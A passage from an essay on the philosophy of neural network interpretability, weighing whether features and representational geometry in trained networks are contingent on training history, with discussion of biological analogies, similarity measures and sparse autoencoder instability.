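Philosophers have two main accounts of what gives a trait a function. On the historical account, a trait's function is whatever its earlier versions did that led selection to preserve it. Hearts pump blood and make thumping sounds, but animals inherited hearts because of the pumping. On the other account, a part's function is what it now contributes to something the whole system does. The citrate transporter has the same function on both accounts. Neither account requires that the trait had to evolve, or that nothing else could have done its job.

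The historical account allows for luck. Mutation produces variants by chance, but selection preserves some of them because of what they do. Similarly, a network's starting weights might happen to make unit 37 respond slightly more to Nonna Anna than the other units do. If gradient descent then strengthens that response because it lowers the loss, the unit has the kind of history that gives it a function. Learning plays the same role in Shea's account of representation. A unit that responded to her face by chance, and that training never strengthened or used, would not have that function.

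The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gives a close parallel to premise 1. Like a woodpecker, it finds grubs in dead wood and digs down to them. It then pulls them out with a long, thin finger. Blount and colleagues explain the anatomical difference by ancestry, since primates lack beaks and birds lack fingers. We have no reason to doubt what the aye-aye's finger is for just because a woodpecker does the same job without one.

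Working circuits can also differ within one kind of animal. A small group of neurons in crustaceans produces the pyloric rhythm, which controls part of the stomach. Pacemaker neurons fire in bursts and inhibit two kinds of follower neuron, so the three groups fire in sequence. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of this circuit, varying the strengths of the connections and the electrical properties of the neurons. Widely different settings produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

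In each working version, the connections help to time the rhythm. A connection may be strong in one animal and weak in another, where some other property compensates. A biologist can explain what it does in the first animal without being wrong about the second. This parallel is weaker than the aye-aye's finger, because the simulations vary the settings of a circuit whose cells keep their roles, while Shalizi imagines networks in which no unit has the role at all.

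The variation is also harder to measure in real animals than in a simulation. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings have confirmed this variation, with animals producing the same rhythm despite structural differences. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a large database of simulated circuits is the right tool for deciding how much real circuits vary.

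### Leftovers that look important

If a feature that arose by chance can have a function, a researcher still has to show that a particular one does. The computer scientist Naomi Saphra argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers often skip this step. They look only at the finished network, find a striking pattern and make up a plausible story about its purpose, like the old stories about how the leopard got its spots.

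Evolution suggests other explanations for such a pattern. It might be a leftover that helped earlier in training but no longer does anything, much as the human tailbone is left over from a tail. Language models at first rely mostly on which words tend to occur together and only later pick up more of grammar, so early machinery could easily fall out of use. The pattern might also be a side effect of something else that training favoured.

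The two accounts of function give different answers for parts that have outlived their original use. The human tailbone is the remnant of a tail that was useful to our distant ancestors, but that doesn't give the bone the same use now. Similarly, a unit for Anna's face might have lowered a network's loss early in training, before later layers came to rely on other units. Its activity might still track her perfectly without contributing anything to the network. A claim that the network *uses* the unit therefore needs evidence about the finished network as well as its past.

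Saphra's best-known example involves image classifiers, which often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra explains that networks perform better when researchers prevent such neurons from forming during training. She suggests that the neurons may be leftovers, or may even impair a network's performance.

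This shows that classifiers don't need the neurons, but not that a classifier with a cat neuron makes no use of it. A network trained without such neurons is a different network, just as a woodpecker is a different animal from an aye-aye. The example does show that a feature can be common without being necessary, so finding a neuron in every training run doesn't establish that the task requires it.

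Removing the neuron from the finished network is a more direct test, but Saphra thinks it can mislead too. If a model gets worse at French without a certain neuron, the neuron might contribute to the model's French, or its removal might disturb many other parts that interact with it. It helps to know when structures and abilities appeared during training. In one kind of language model, Saphra's team saw a particular internal structure form immediately before the model improved rapidly at difficult points of grammar.

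Training history can also show whether two runs have found different solutions. Saphra's colleagues fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which generalized differently. But one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would eventually have joined the other. Earlier checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, while those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it. Without that check, slower runs could have been mistaken for runs that had settled on a different solution, and premise 2 would have looked stronger than it was.

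In the Gradient piece, Saphra accepts that some claims about a network don't depend on its training history. For example, a researcher can establish that a neuron responds to a certain property by studying only the finished network. Saphra compares this to how ancient people could see what many organs were for: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators."

### Features followed through training

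Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, followed features through the training of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They took seven checkpoints of each model, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. At every checkpoint they trained separate sparse autoencoders on four layers, then matched dictionary entries between checkpoints by how similarly the entries responded to the same text. They could follow around 50 entries in each model through at least four of the six checkpoints after the start, and they call these entries *carriers*.

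By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the carriers existed in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one. They already responded to nearly the same things as they did at the end of training, but their directions were nearly unrelated to the final ones and kept changing through most of training.

About a third of the carriers were weakly active before training began, so the random starting weights may have given them a head start. But the text also seems to have affected which features lasted. In the smaller model, 43% of the features with the most varied activity at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of the least varied. This looks something like chance variation followed by selection, although Stecher and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational.

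They also tested whether the carriers mattered, by removing all of them at once from the finished model and measuring how much worse it predicted text. For comparison, they removed similar numbers of two other kinds of entry. Some had been just as broad as the carriers, in that their activity covered that of many other entries, but hadn't persisted. The rest covered no others. The table gives the increase in loss, in nats:

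| Entries removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Broad entries that didn't persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Entries that covered no others | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The evidence that persistent features matter more is clearer in the larger model, because the smaller model's uncertainty ranges for the first two rows overlap considerably (0.51 to 1.26 and 0.27 to 0.90).

The result gives some reason not to trust a feature just because it has a neat label. In the smaller model, 32 carriers had fairly clear interpretations, such as words like "Although" and "However" at the start of a sentence. Removing all 32 raised the loss by just 0.001. The other 19 responded mostly to patterns such as encoding errors and fragments of characters, and removing them raised the loss by 0.91. Both estimates are imprecise, and an average over all text could hide a feature that matters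 in a few places. Still, this is the kind of case Saphra warns about, in which the features that are easiest to explain seem to affect the model's performance least.

The late change in direction is harder to interpret. When Stecher and colleagues reset the carriers in the finished models to their directions from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, about as much as when they removed the carriers. They conclude that learning the directions takes up most of training. But part of what looks like slow learning may be a rotation of the whole residual stream. McCann found such a rotation during the training of a Pythia model, and a feature's direction would turn with it. Later layers would then read along new axes, so an old direction would fail even if the feature's relation to those layers had hardly changed.

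On either explanation, a feature is easier to identify across training by what it responds to than by its coordinates. A direction that represents sentence openings at the end of training may represent nothing in particular at step 1,000, even though the model already has a feature for sentence openings in another direction.

### Two ways to draw a skull

A network's history can also affect how it organizes what it represents. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture. Plotting any hidden neuron's activity at every position also produces a picture, so one can see how the network builds the skull.

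The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing, from 15 at a time, the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. The network draws a skull, which nobody had set out to make. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it in standard layers, then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the picture.

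The two networks produced outputs that looked identical, but their hidden neurons showed different patterns. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns.

As a simplified example, suppose the skull's eyes are dark spots one unit to the left and right of the midline. One network could compute each pixel's distance from the midline and darken pixels where it equals 1. Another could draw one spot on the left and another on the right. Both networks produce the same picture, but increasing one weight in the first darkens both eyes, while increasing one weight in the second darkens only one eye.

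Kumar and colleagues similarly varied individual weights in the real networks. In the Picbreeder network, changing some weights altered a single meaningful feature, such as how far the mouth opened, and changing one made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. They call the trained network's organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. They hypothesize that ordinary training tends to produce such representations, perhaps in large models too.

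Kumar and colleagues doubt that the trained network's features would be tidy on rotated axes, because its neurons contain so much fine, irregular detail. They also varied the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder skull changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull lost its structure. This is good evidence about these two networks, but Kumar and colleagues examine only two other Picbreeder pictures as closely.

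This case is a problem for Premise 3. You can't tell from the picture a network draws whether it represents both eyes through one shared state, and a different history would have led to a different answer. Yet this is a fact about the network, because it determines what happens when someone changes the weights or trains it further. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which two representations are equivalent when observed but differ under intervention. The theorems about equivalent networks don't rule this out, because they require agreement at every possible input, and a network with the shared state and one without it have to match only on a grid of pixels.

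However, the difference between the skulls probably isn't due to the seed. The ancestors of the Picbreeder skull first became symmetric, then looked something like a face, and then a skull, so the later pictures inherited the earlier regularities. In a 2011 study, Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, one of Kumar's co-authors, gave a similar evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder images as fixed targets. It produced networks with many more neurons and connections than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore suspect that searching without a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

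Evidence that language models are fractured in the same way is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues mention that GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals, which suggests it had separate mechanisms for adding different things. But GPT-3 could also have had one mechanism that received bad inputs when the objects were animals. GPT-4 gets such sums right, but as with the skulls, correct output doesn't establish whether it has a single way of adding.

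### Generalizing from one network to others

Contingency limits what researchers can conclude from a single network. In a 1995 essay, Beatty argued that generalizations specific to biology, rather than those that follow from physics or chemistry, describe outcomes that evolution need not have produced. Such generalizations can be true without being laws. Likewise, a finding that unit 37 tracks Anna's face can be true of one network without being a law, because training need not have produced that result.

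Similar performance is a poor guide to how far a finding will generalize. Lenski's populations have nearly the same fitness in their usual medium but differ much more on other foods. Likewise, *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* describes pyloric circuits that have the same rhythm under normal conditions but break down differently at extreme temperatures. Two networks with equal test scores may therefore use different features and fail on different unfamiliar inputs, so a safety test that relies on a feature in one may not work in the other.

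Blount and colleagues conclude from 51 laboratory studies and from comparisons of wild species that evolution repeats itself more often among close relatives, which share more of their history. Later selection can also reduce differences. When researchers moved bacteria from all 12 populations to a medium containing maltose, a different sugar, their growth differed greatly at first but became much more alike within 1,000 generations. In other experiments of this kind, genetic differences from the populations' separate histories often remained even when fitness converged. Two models fine-tuned on the same task could likewise end up with similar scores while keeping different features.

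Researchers can retrain a network to check whether a feature appears every time, but a few runs give only weak evidence. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of all possible runs. The chance of finding it in all of five independent runs is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. So finding it in all five can't confidently rule out that nearly half of all possible runs would lack it.

Saphra told Quanta Magazine that her team had compared many training runs to see whether networks with a certain internal structure also generalized in a certain way. Such a comparison is possible only because training doesn't always produce the same result. A consistent link across seeds is better evidence that the structure matters than anything a single finished network could provide.

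Researchers could also copy Blount's replays directly, by restarting training from saved checkpoints with the data in a new order. If a unit for Anna's face appeared in few runs from the original starting weights but in nearly all runs from step 1,000, something in the first 1,000 steps must have made it likely. Brown and colleagues' experiment with shared early layers was a partial version of this test. Stecher and colleagues' results suggest saving many checkpoints from the first 1% of training. Their own study had no checkpoints between the random starting weights and step 1,000.

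## Whether only the shared geometry represents

If another training run would have encoded Nonna Anna's face in a different unit, or in no single unit, one response is to stop attributing content to units and directions. Someone who accepts premise 3 could say that a network represents things only through what it shares with every equally good network. The usual candidate for this shared feature is geometry, meaning the distances between the activation vectors for different inputs. A random rotation, like the one McCann found between models with different seeds, changes every coordinate but none of these distances.

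### State-space semantics

Paul Churchland holds that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings (see Laakso and Cottrell 2012, *Churchland on Connectionism*). Townsend (2023) groups this view with other "structural-resemblance" accounts, in which relations between representations mirror relations between the things they represent. An early example was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text. Its hidden layer placed "k" close to the hard "c" and separated vowels from consonants.

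The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that Churchland had only moved the old problem of sameness of meaning from concepts to axes. Two people's concepts can have similar positions only if they lie in the same space, and two spaces are the same only if their axes mean the same things, so we would need to know when two axes have the same meaning before we could compare any concepts. Two networks, for example, may have different numbers of hidden units, with nothing to pair one network's axes with the other's.

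Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that comparing two networks doesn't require matching their axes. They measured the distance between every pair of inputs in each network's hidden layer, then correlated the two lists of distances. This works for layers of any size, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either layer doesn't change the correlation.

They tested the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks different codes for the same samples, much as different species have different eyes. One code used 12 decimal numbers for the light at different wavelengths, another wrote those numbers in binary, and a third turned them into bell-shaped bumps of activity. The correlations were all above 0.87 between networks with the same code but different starting weights, and above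 0.8 between networks that used different codes from these three.

Part of this agreement was already in the inputs, since the distances under the decimal and bump codes were almost perfectly correlated before training. In a second, more convincing experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only 0.23 with their inputs, so they hadn't simply copied the input distances. However, the correlation between these networks and ones that received only each sample's serial number was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell suspected that the networks hadn't trained for long enough.

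Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, answered that the method compares the wrong spaces. The axes of a semantic space are properties, such as the width of a nose, while the axes of a neural space are neurons. So showing that two brains arrange their neural states alike doesn't show that the states mean the same thing.

The album network's four kinds of picture form a square in its hidden layer, and a network for dogs and snow could have exactly the same square. The distances between the points therefore don't determine which square is about Anna. Laakso and Cottrell know what each point stands for because they label it with the input that produced it, so the connection to the world comes from the labels.

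Churchland accepted that causal relations to the world help to fix content. Fodor and Lepore ask why such a relation could make an axis stand for redness but couldn't make a state stand for dogs directly, regardless of its position in the space. The same question applies to a unit for Anna's face.

### Three pictures in three networks

Equivalent networks don't all share the same geometry either. The original album network gives a picture of Anna indoors the hidden state (1, 0), a picture taken outdoors without her (0, 1), and a picture taken indoors without her (0, 0). Rotating the layer so that (a, b) becomes (0.6a + 0.8b, −0.8a + 0.6b) changes these states to (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 0). The second album network, which an invertible matrix produced from the first, gives the same pictures the states (1, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0).

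| Distance between | Original | Rotated | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna indoors and outdoors without her | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Anna indoors and neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| Outdoors without her and neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.24 |

With suitable output weights, all three networks score the pictures 3, 1 and 0. But the two pictures that are farthest apart in the original network are the closest together in the second. The distances in these two networks have a correlation of −0.76, even though the networks give the same output for every possible input. Someone who counts only what all equivalent networks share as representation would have to exclude distances as well as units. To keep distances, they would need a reason to ignore networks like the second one, for instance that training rarely produces them.

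### Plato and Aristotle

Researchers now compare much larger networks using several measures of similarity. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, note that such a table "abstracts from the roles of individual neurons". Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of dot products between activation vectors, after subtracting the average vector. A third measure finds each input's *k* nearest neighbours in both networks and counts how many are the same. Rotating a layer affects none of these scores, but a general invertible map can change all of them.

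In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives. They based this partly on experiments that compared how vision models represent images with how language models represent the captions. An image and its caption had some of the same nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model, and the overlap was greater for more capable models.

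Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that much of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the models. One cause is layer width, which raises the CKA score even between unrelated layers. If two such layers each have *d* independent, equally variable dimensions, their score on *n* inputs is roughly *d*/*n* when *d* is much smaller than *n*. With 1,000 inputs, the score is about 0.01 for 10 dimensions and about 0.1 for 100. The share of an input's *k* nearest neighbours that two unrelated layers have in common is *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which doesn't depend on width.

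Depth also matters, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models offer 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models offer 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs, recalculated the final score each time, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The global convergence then largely disappeared. Models with different training still placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*.

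The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that correcting the best match over layers could reverse the trend in CKA. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction turned a rise in similarity with size (0.68) into a fall (−0.85). They could predict this drop from features of the individual models. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the language models, the trend kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

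The neighbour results also depend on the scale of the comparison. Koepke and colleagues reported in 2026 that the overlap collapses on larger sets of inputs if *k* stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the changing scale. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 inputs but only the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger test measures agreement about much smaller differences. When *k* grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable.

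These disagreements make "the shared geometry" ambiguous. If all distances between inputs are the same in two networks, every input's nearest neighbours are the same too, but the reverse isn't true. Stretching the larger distances more than the smaller ones can lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours. Anyone who claims that the shared geometry represents therefore has to specify which relations between inputs count. The evidence is strongest for nearest neighbours, which preserve the least of the geometry.

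### Differences that aren't errors

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the idea that capable systems converge on one best representation. An animal's *Umwelt* is the world as it perceives it, which depends on its senses, needs and abilities. Bees see ultraviolet light but not red, and ultraviolet patterns help them find flowers. Bosch and colleagues argue that how similar two systems' representations are depends on how similar their constraints are. For artificial networks, these constraints include architecture, training data and objectives.

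On the Platonic view, representations that only some systems have look like errors or unfinished learning. Bosch and colleagues reply that many of the differences are systematic. For example, standard image classifiers rely more on texture and less on overall shape than people do. A network trained to recognize dog breeds also detects different features from one trained to find tumours, and neither is a worse model of the world.

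If they are right, discarding whatever isn't shared would discard some genuine representations. The bee's sensitivity to ultraviolet is still about flowers even though humans lack it. It would also be odd if what a network represents depended on which other networks we compared it with. Adding a tumour detector to the set would reduce what all the networks share, but it couldn't change what the dog classifier represents.

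This argument is weaker for differences between seeds. Bosch and colleagues mention that networks with different starting weights also differ systematically, but these networks can have the same architecture, data and objective, so different constraints don't explain why they differ. A defender of geometry could compare only networks with the same constraints, but the album networks would still be a problem because they do the same task with the same architecture.

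### What identical behaviour guarantees

The theorem in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* identifies what two models must have in common if their behaviour is the same. It concerns the last hidden layer, from which a linear readout computes the output scores, and it has four main conditions:

- Both models' last hidden layers have the same number of dimensions, *d*.
- The first model's hidden states vary enough across the inputs to span all *d* dimensions.
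- Both readout matrices have rank *d*, so no direction in either layer is invisible to every output.
- The models give exactly the same scores on every input in the comparison.

Suppose the two models have hidden states **h** and **h′** and readout matrices **V** and **V′**. Identical scores mean that **V′h′** = **Vh**. Because **V′** has rank *d*, some matrix **L** undoes it, so **h′** = **LVh**, and a linear map takes one model's hidden states to the other's. This map is invertible, because otherwise some change in **h** would alter the first model's scores without altering the second's. If the readouts also add constants, the map may include a constant shift, making it *affine*.

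The album networks fail the third condition because they have two hidden dimensions but only one output, so the readout matrix has rank 1. That is why the third network could lack a direction for Anna. A second output for her presence would raise the rank to 2, and the theorem would apply. Language models usually have far more output tokens than hidden dimensions, which makes the condition easier to meet.

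The guarantee for models with identical behaviour is almost the opposite of what the geometric view needs. That view keeps distances and discards readable directions. An affine map can change distances and angles, as the second album network shows, but it preserves which properties a weighted sum can read, so a direction for Anna in one model's final layer has a counterpart in the other's.

The exact theorem doesn't apply to retrained models, because they don't give exactly the same scores, and it doesn't cover earlier layers. An approximate version allows small differences in the scores, but its guarantee weakens if some hidden direction barely affects the outputs. In experiments, the same approach transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B, a language model from a separate family, without labelled examples for Mistral. The idea can therefore be useful even where the exact theorem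 doesn't apply.

### Which demands fix the distances?

The linear networks of Braun and colleagues show how much freedom remains, and what removes it. They sort the networks with the lowest possible training error into a general group and three special ones:

| Solutions | Similarities between hidden states | Noise they withstand best |
|---|---|---|
| General | Almost arbitrary | Neither kind in particular |
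| Least-squares | Almost arbitrary | Noise in the inputs |
| Smallest hidden activations | Fixed | Noise in the inputs |
| Smallest weights | Fixed | Noise in the weights |

Requiring small activations or small weights fixes the geometry, but the two requirements produce different geometries. In Braun and colleagues' hierarchy task, the inputs were random vectors. With the smallest activations, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden states. With the smallest weights, the hidden states also reflected the random input vectors, and the hierarchy was only faintly visible.

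Minimizing the weights in the album network removes Anna's direction. The sum of the squared weights is 12 in the original network and 36 in the second. The minimum is about 6.3, reached by a network whose hidden layer carries only the score 3x₁ + x₂. Distances between pictures in that layer are proportional to differences in their scores, so the outdoor picture lies one-third of the way from "neither" to "Anna indoors". This geometry is well defined and doesn't depend on the seed, but it reflects how the album scores pictures rather than who is in them.

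Braun and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers compare networks without knowing which kind of solution they have. They let pairs of least-squares networks drift through their possible solutions while each network kept computing the same function, which differed from its partner's. RSA sometimes found a statistically significant similarity between the two and sometimes didn't. The results were stable for networks with the smallest weights.

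Real training may favour such solutions, which would help explain why separately trained networks often look alike. Shi and colleagues likewise prove that the training procedure determines whether distances agree across runs of a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its inputs. But several of their predictions failed in trained networks outside the theory's assumptions, so these results may not carry over to large models.

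### Strong signals and important ones

Similarity measures can also miss features that a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two independent properties of its input. One was easy, because a weighted sum could compute it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one only about 5%.

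Suppose one coordinate of a layer is 3 or −3 depending on the easy property, and another is 1 or −1 depending on the hard one. Two inputs that differ only in the easy property are 6 apart, and two that differ only in the hard one are 2 apart, so a table of distances mostly reflects the easy property. But the next layer can multiply the second coordinate by 3 and use both properties equally.

When Lampinen and colleagues used RSA, a network that had learned both properties looked very similar to networks that had learned only the easy one and very different from networks that had learned only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that RSA can mislead researchers about mechanisms.

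This is partly because networks tend to learn easy properties first. Training on the hard property beforehand narrowed the gap. Networks can also encode a hard property in several natural ways that no linear map connects. For instance, two networks can compute XOR with internal boundaries in different places, so both may represent the answer even though their hidden layers look different. Some of the convergence researchers see may therefore come from easy features that every network learns.

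A system can compute with information that isn't apparent from its visible geometry. Homomorphic encryption is an extreme case, in which a computer calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it. The results are correct, but the intermediate states look scrambled to anyone without the key. This method is too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks may use simpler codes for similar practical reasons.

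### The same distances, used differently

The geometric view has a more basic problem, which would remain even if researchers measured every distance perfectly. Suppose two networks both have the original album network's hidden layer, so their distances are identical. One has output weights of (3, 1), and the other has (0, 1). The first uses both Anna's presence and the outdoor setting, while the second uses only the setting. If representation requires use, only the first network represents Anna, but comparing the hidden layers could not reveal this difference.

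Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about brains. In a small brain, a certain pattern of activity might make the animal flee. If the same neurons, with the same connections among them, were part of a larger brain, the pattern could still occur, but it may no longer cause flight or have any other effect, because its role depends on how the other neurons respond to it.

Landau and Keren apply this to the Platonic hypothesis. They accept that alignment can show that models organize information in similar ways, but deny that it settles what any state is about. They argue that to settle this, researchers need to identify the states that carry the content and find out how later parts of the model use them.

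A defender of geometry could also consider the later layers, and say that a network represents a difference only if its distances reflect the difference and its outputs depend on it. This is more plausible, but it makes the account depend on directions as well as distances. On any one input, the next layer receives a single activation vector, not its distances from the vectors for other inputs, and it responds to that vector only along the directions its weights define.

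Interventions can test whether a network uses a direction, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose their targets using the same methods that favour strong signals. Researchers may therefore confirm that the easy feature matters and never test the hard one. A strong intervention can also mask the effects of other mechanisms, which makes the chosen feature look like the only cause. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour. In their example, changing the easy feature's direction would leave the answers about the hard feature unexplained, so researchers would know to keep looking.

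## Whether learned directions belong to the network or to the method that finds them

If what a network represents depends on the directions its later layers use, researchers need a way to find those directions, and they often use a sparse autoencoder. But two autoencoders trained on the same network can produce different directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 directions each on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed for the autoencoders' starting weights. Only 30% of the directions from one autoencoder had a close counterpart in the other.

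Llama's weights were the same both times, so the chance differences came entirely from the method. This is a more serious problem than differences between retrained networks. A network's use of unit 37 for Nonna Anna's face is arbitrary, but its later layers depend on it. If one dictionary has an entry for her face and the next doesn't, no difference in the network explains why, so the entry may be an arbitrary description, like an axis that a psychologist has rotated. The comparison with the genetic code doesn't help here, because a cell uses its codons, whereas Llama doesn't use a dictionary that researchers trained afterwards.

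The problem mainly undermines attempts to list all of a model's features. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) describes the view that a large enough list of features would fully describe a model. A single feature can be useful for steering even if that view is false. But if each run produces a different list, researchers can't call any one of them the complete list of the model's features unless something in the model favours it.

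### How sparsity can fix the axes

Independent component analysis, which can separate voices recorded by several microphones, avoids the rotation problem of factor analysis for some kinds of data. Its standard form requires independent sources, at most one of which follows a bell curve, and at least as many measurements as sources. The data then determine the axes except for their order, sign and scale.

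Sparse features are a simple case. Suppose a layer has one coordinate for Anna and one for being outdoors, and each feature is independently present in 10% of pictures. An average of 0.2 coordinates per picture are nonzero on these axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, a picture with only one of the features makes both coordinates nonzero, and the average rises to 0.37. A method that favors fewer nonzero coordinates will therefore select the original axes.

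A layer in superposition has more features than dimensions, so the standard form doesn't apply. Sparsity can still determine the directions, and Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Position*, using a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. The theorem requires that no two different combinations of at most *k* dictionary entries produce the same vector. This *spark condition* holds when any 2*k* of the entries are linearly independent.

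The five directions in a pentagon meet this condition for *k* = 1, because each points a different way. They fail it for *k* = 2, because several different pairs can produce the same point in the plane. If two dictionaries both meet the condition and exactly rebuild a suitable set of examples using *k* entries per example, they are identical except for the order and scale of their entries.

Real activations probably meet these conditions only in part. Most features are absent from most text, so their values are nothing like a bell curve. But they aren't independent, since a passage about Einstein is also likely to be about physics. The reconstructions aren't exact either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders with 16,384 entries, 64 of them active at a time, explained about 89% of the variance in GPT-2's activations.

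The number of examples in the theorem can also be enormous. It is *k* times the square of the number of ways to choose *k* entries from the dictionary, or about 10³⁶³ for the GPT-2 autoencoders. That many examples are sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. The formula gives 940,800 examples for this case, but one kind of autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97.

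### Which entries come back

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders with different seeds on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order. They counted a direction as recurring in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of directions recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The second group shrank with longer training but levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens.

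Paulo and Belrose found less agreement, partly because they used a stricter test, which required both the weights that detect a feature and the direction that writes it to match. In Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 entries each shared 42% of their entries. With nine dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still appeared in none of the other eight. Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew, so training larger ones is unlikely to solve the problem.

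The stable entries, which are the ones that come back, also matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable entries, taking four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable entries still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. Automatic explanations used the word "substring" for 39% of the unstable entries and 11% of the stable ones.

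But an entry can have a convincing label without being stable. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The label predicted the entry's activity well, scoring 0.87 out of 1, yet the entry's best match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the entries could also get high explanation scores, but few of them recurred, so checking stability revealed a failure that would not have been visible from the labels alone.

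### Splitting and combining

A dictionary's entries also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders find units that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared GPT-2 dictionaries of different sizes by moving entries from a larger one into a smaller one. Adding an entry unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had one for the phrase "make sure" that was unlike any in the dictionary with 768.

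Other entries in the larger dictionary were narrower versions of ones in the smaller, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Bricken and colleagues had earlier seen an entry for text in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three entries for different parts of such text. Splitting alone might just mean that larger dictionaries give more detail. But some entries in the larger dictionary seemed to combine several from the smaller, which is harder to explain as added detail.

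Leask and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of shapes, each in one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe every picture by combining a colour entry with a shape entry, while a dictionary with nine can have an entry for each combination, such as "blue square". If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, describing a blue square takes a total activity of 2 with the six-entry dictionary but only √2 (about 1.41) with the nine-entry one. Both dictionaries rebuild the picture perfectly, but the usual sparsity penalty favours the nine-entry one even if the network handles colour and shape separately. Sparsity can therefore single out one dictionary here, but not necessarily the one the network uses.

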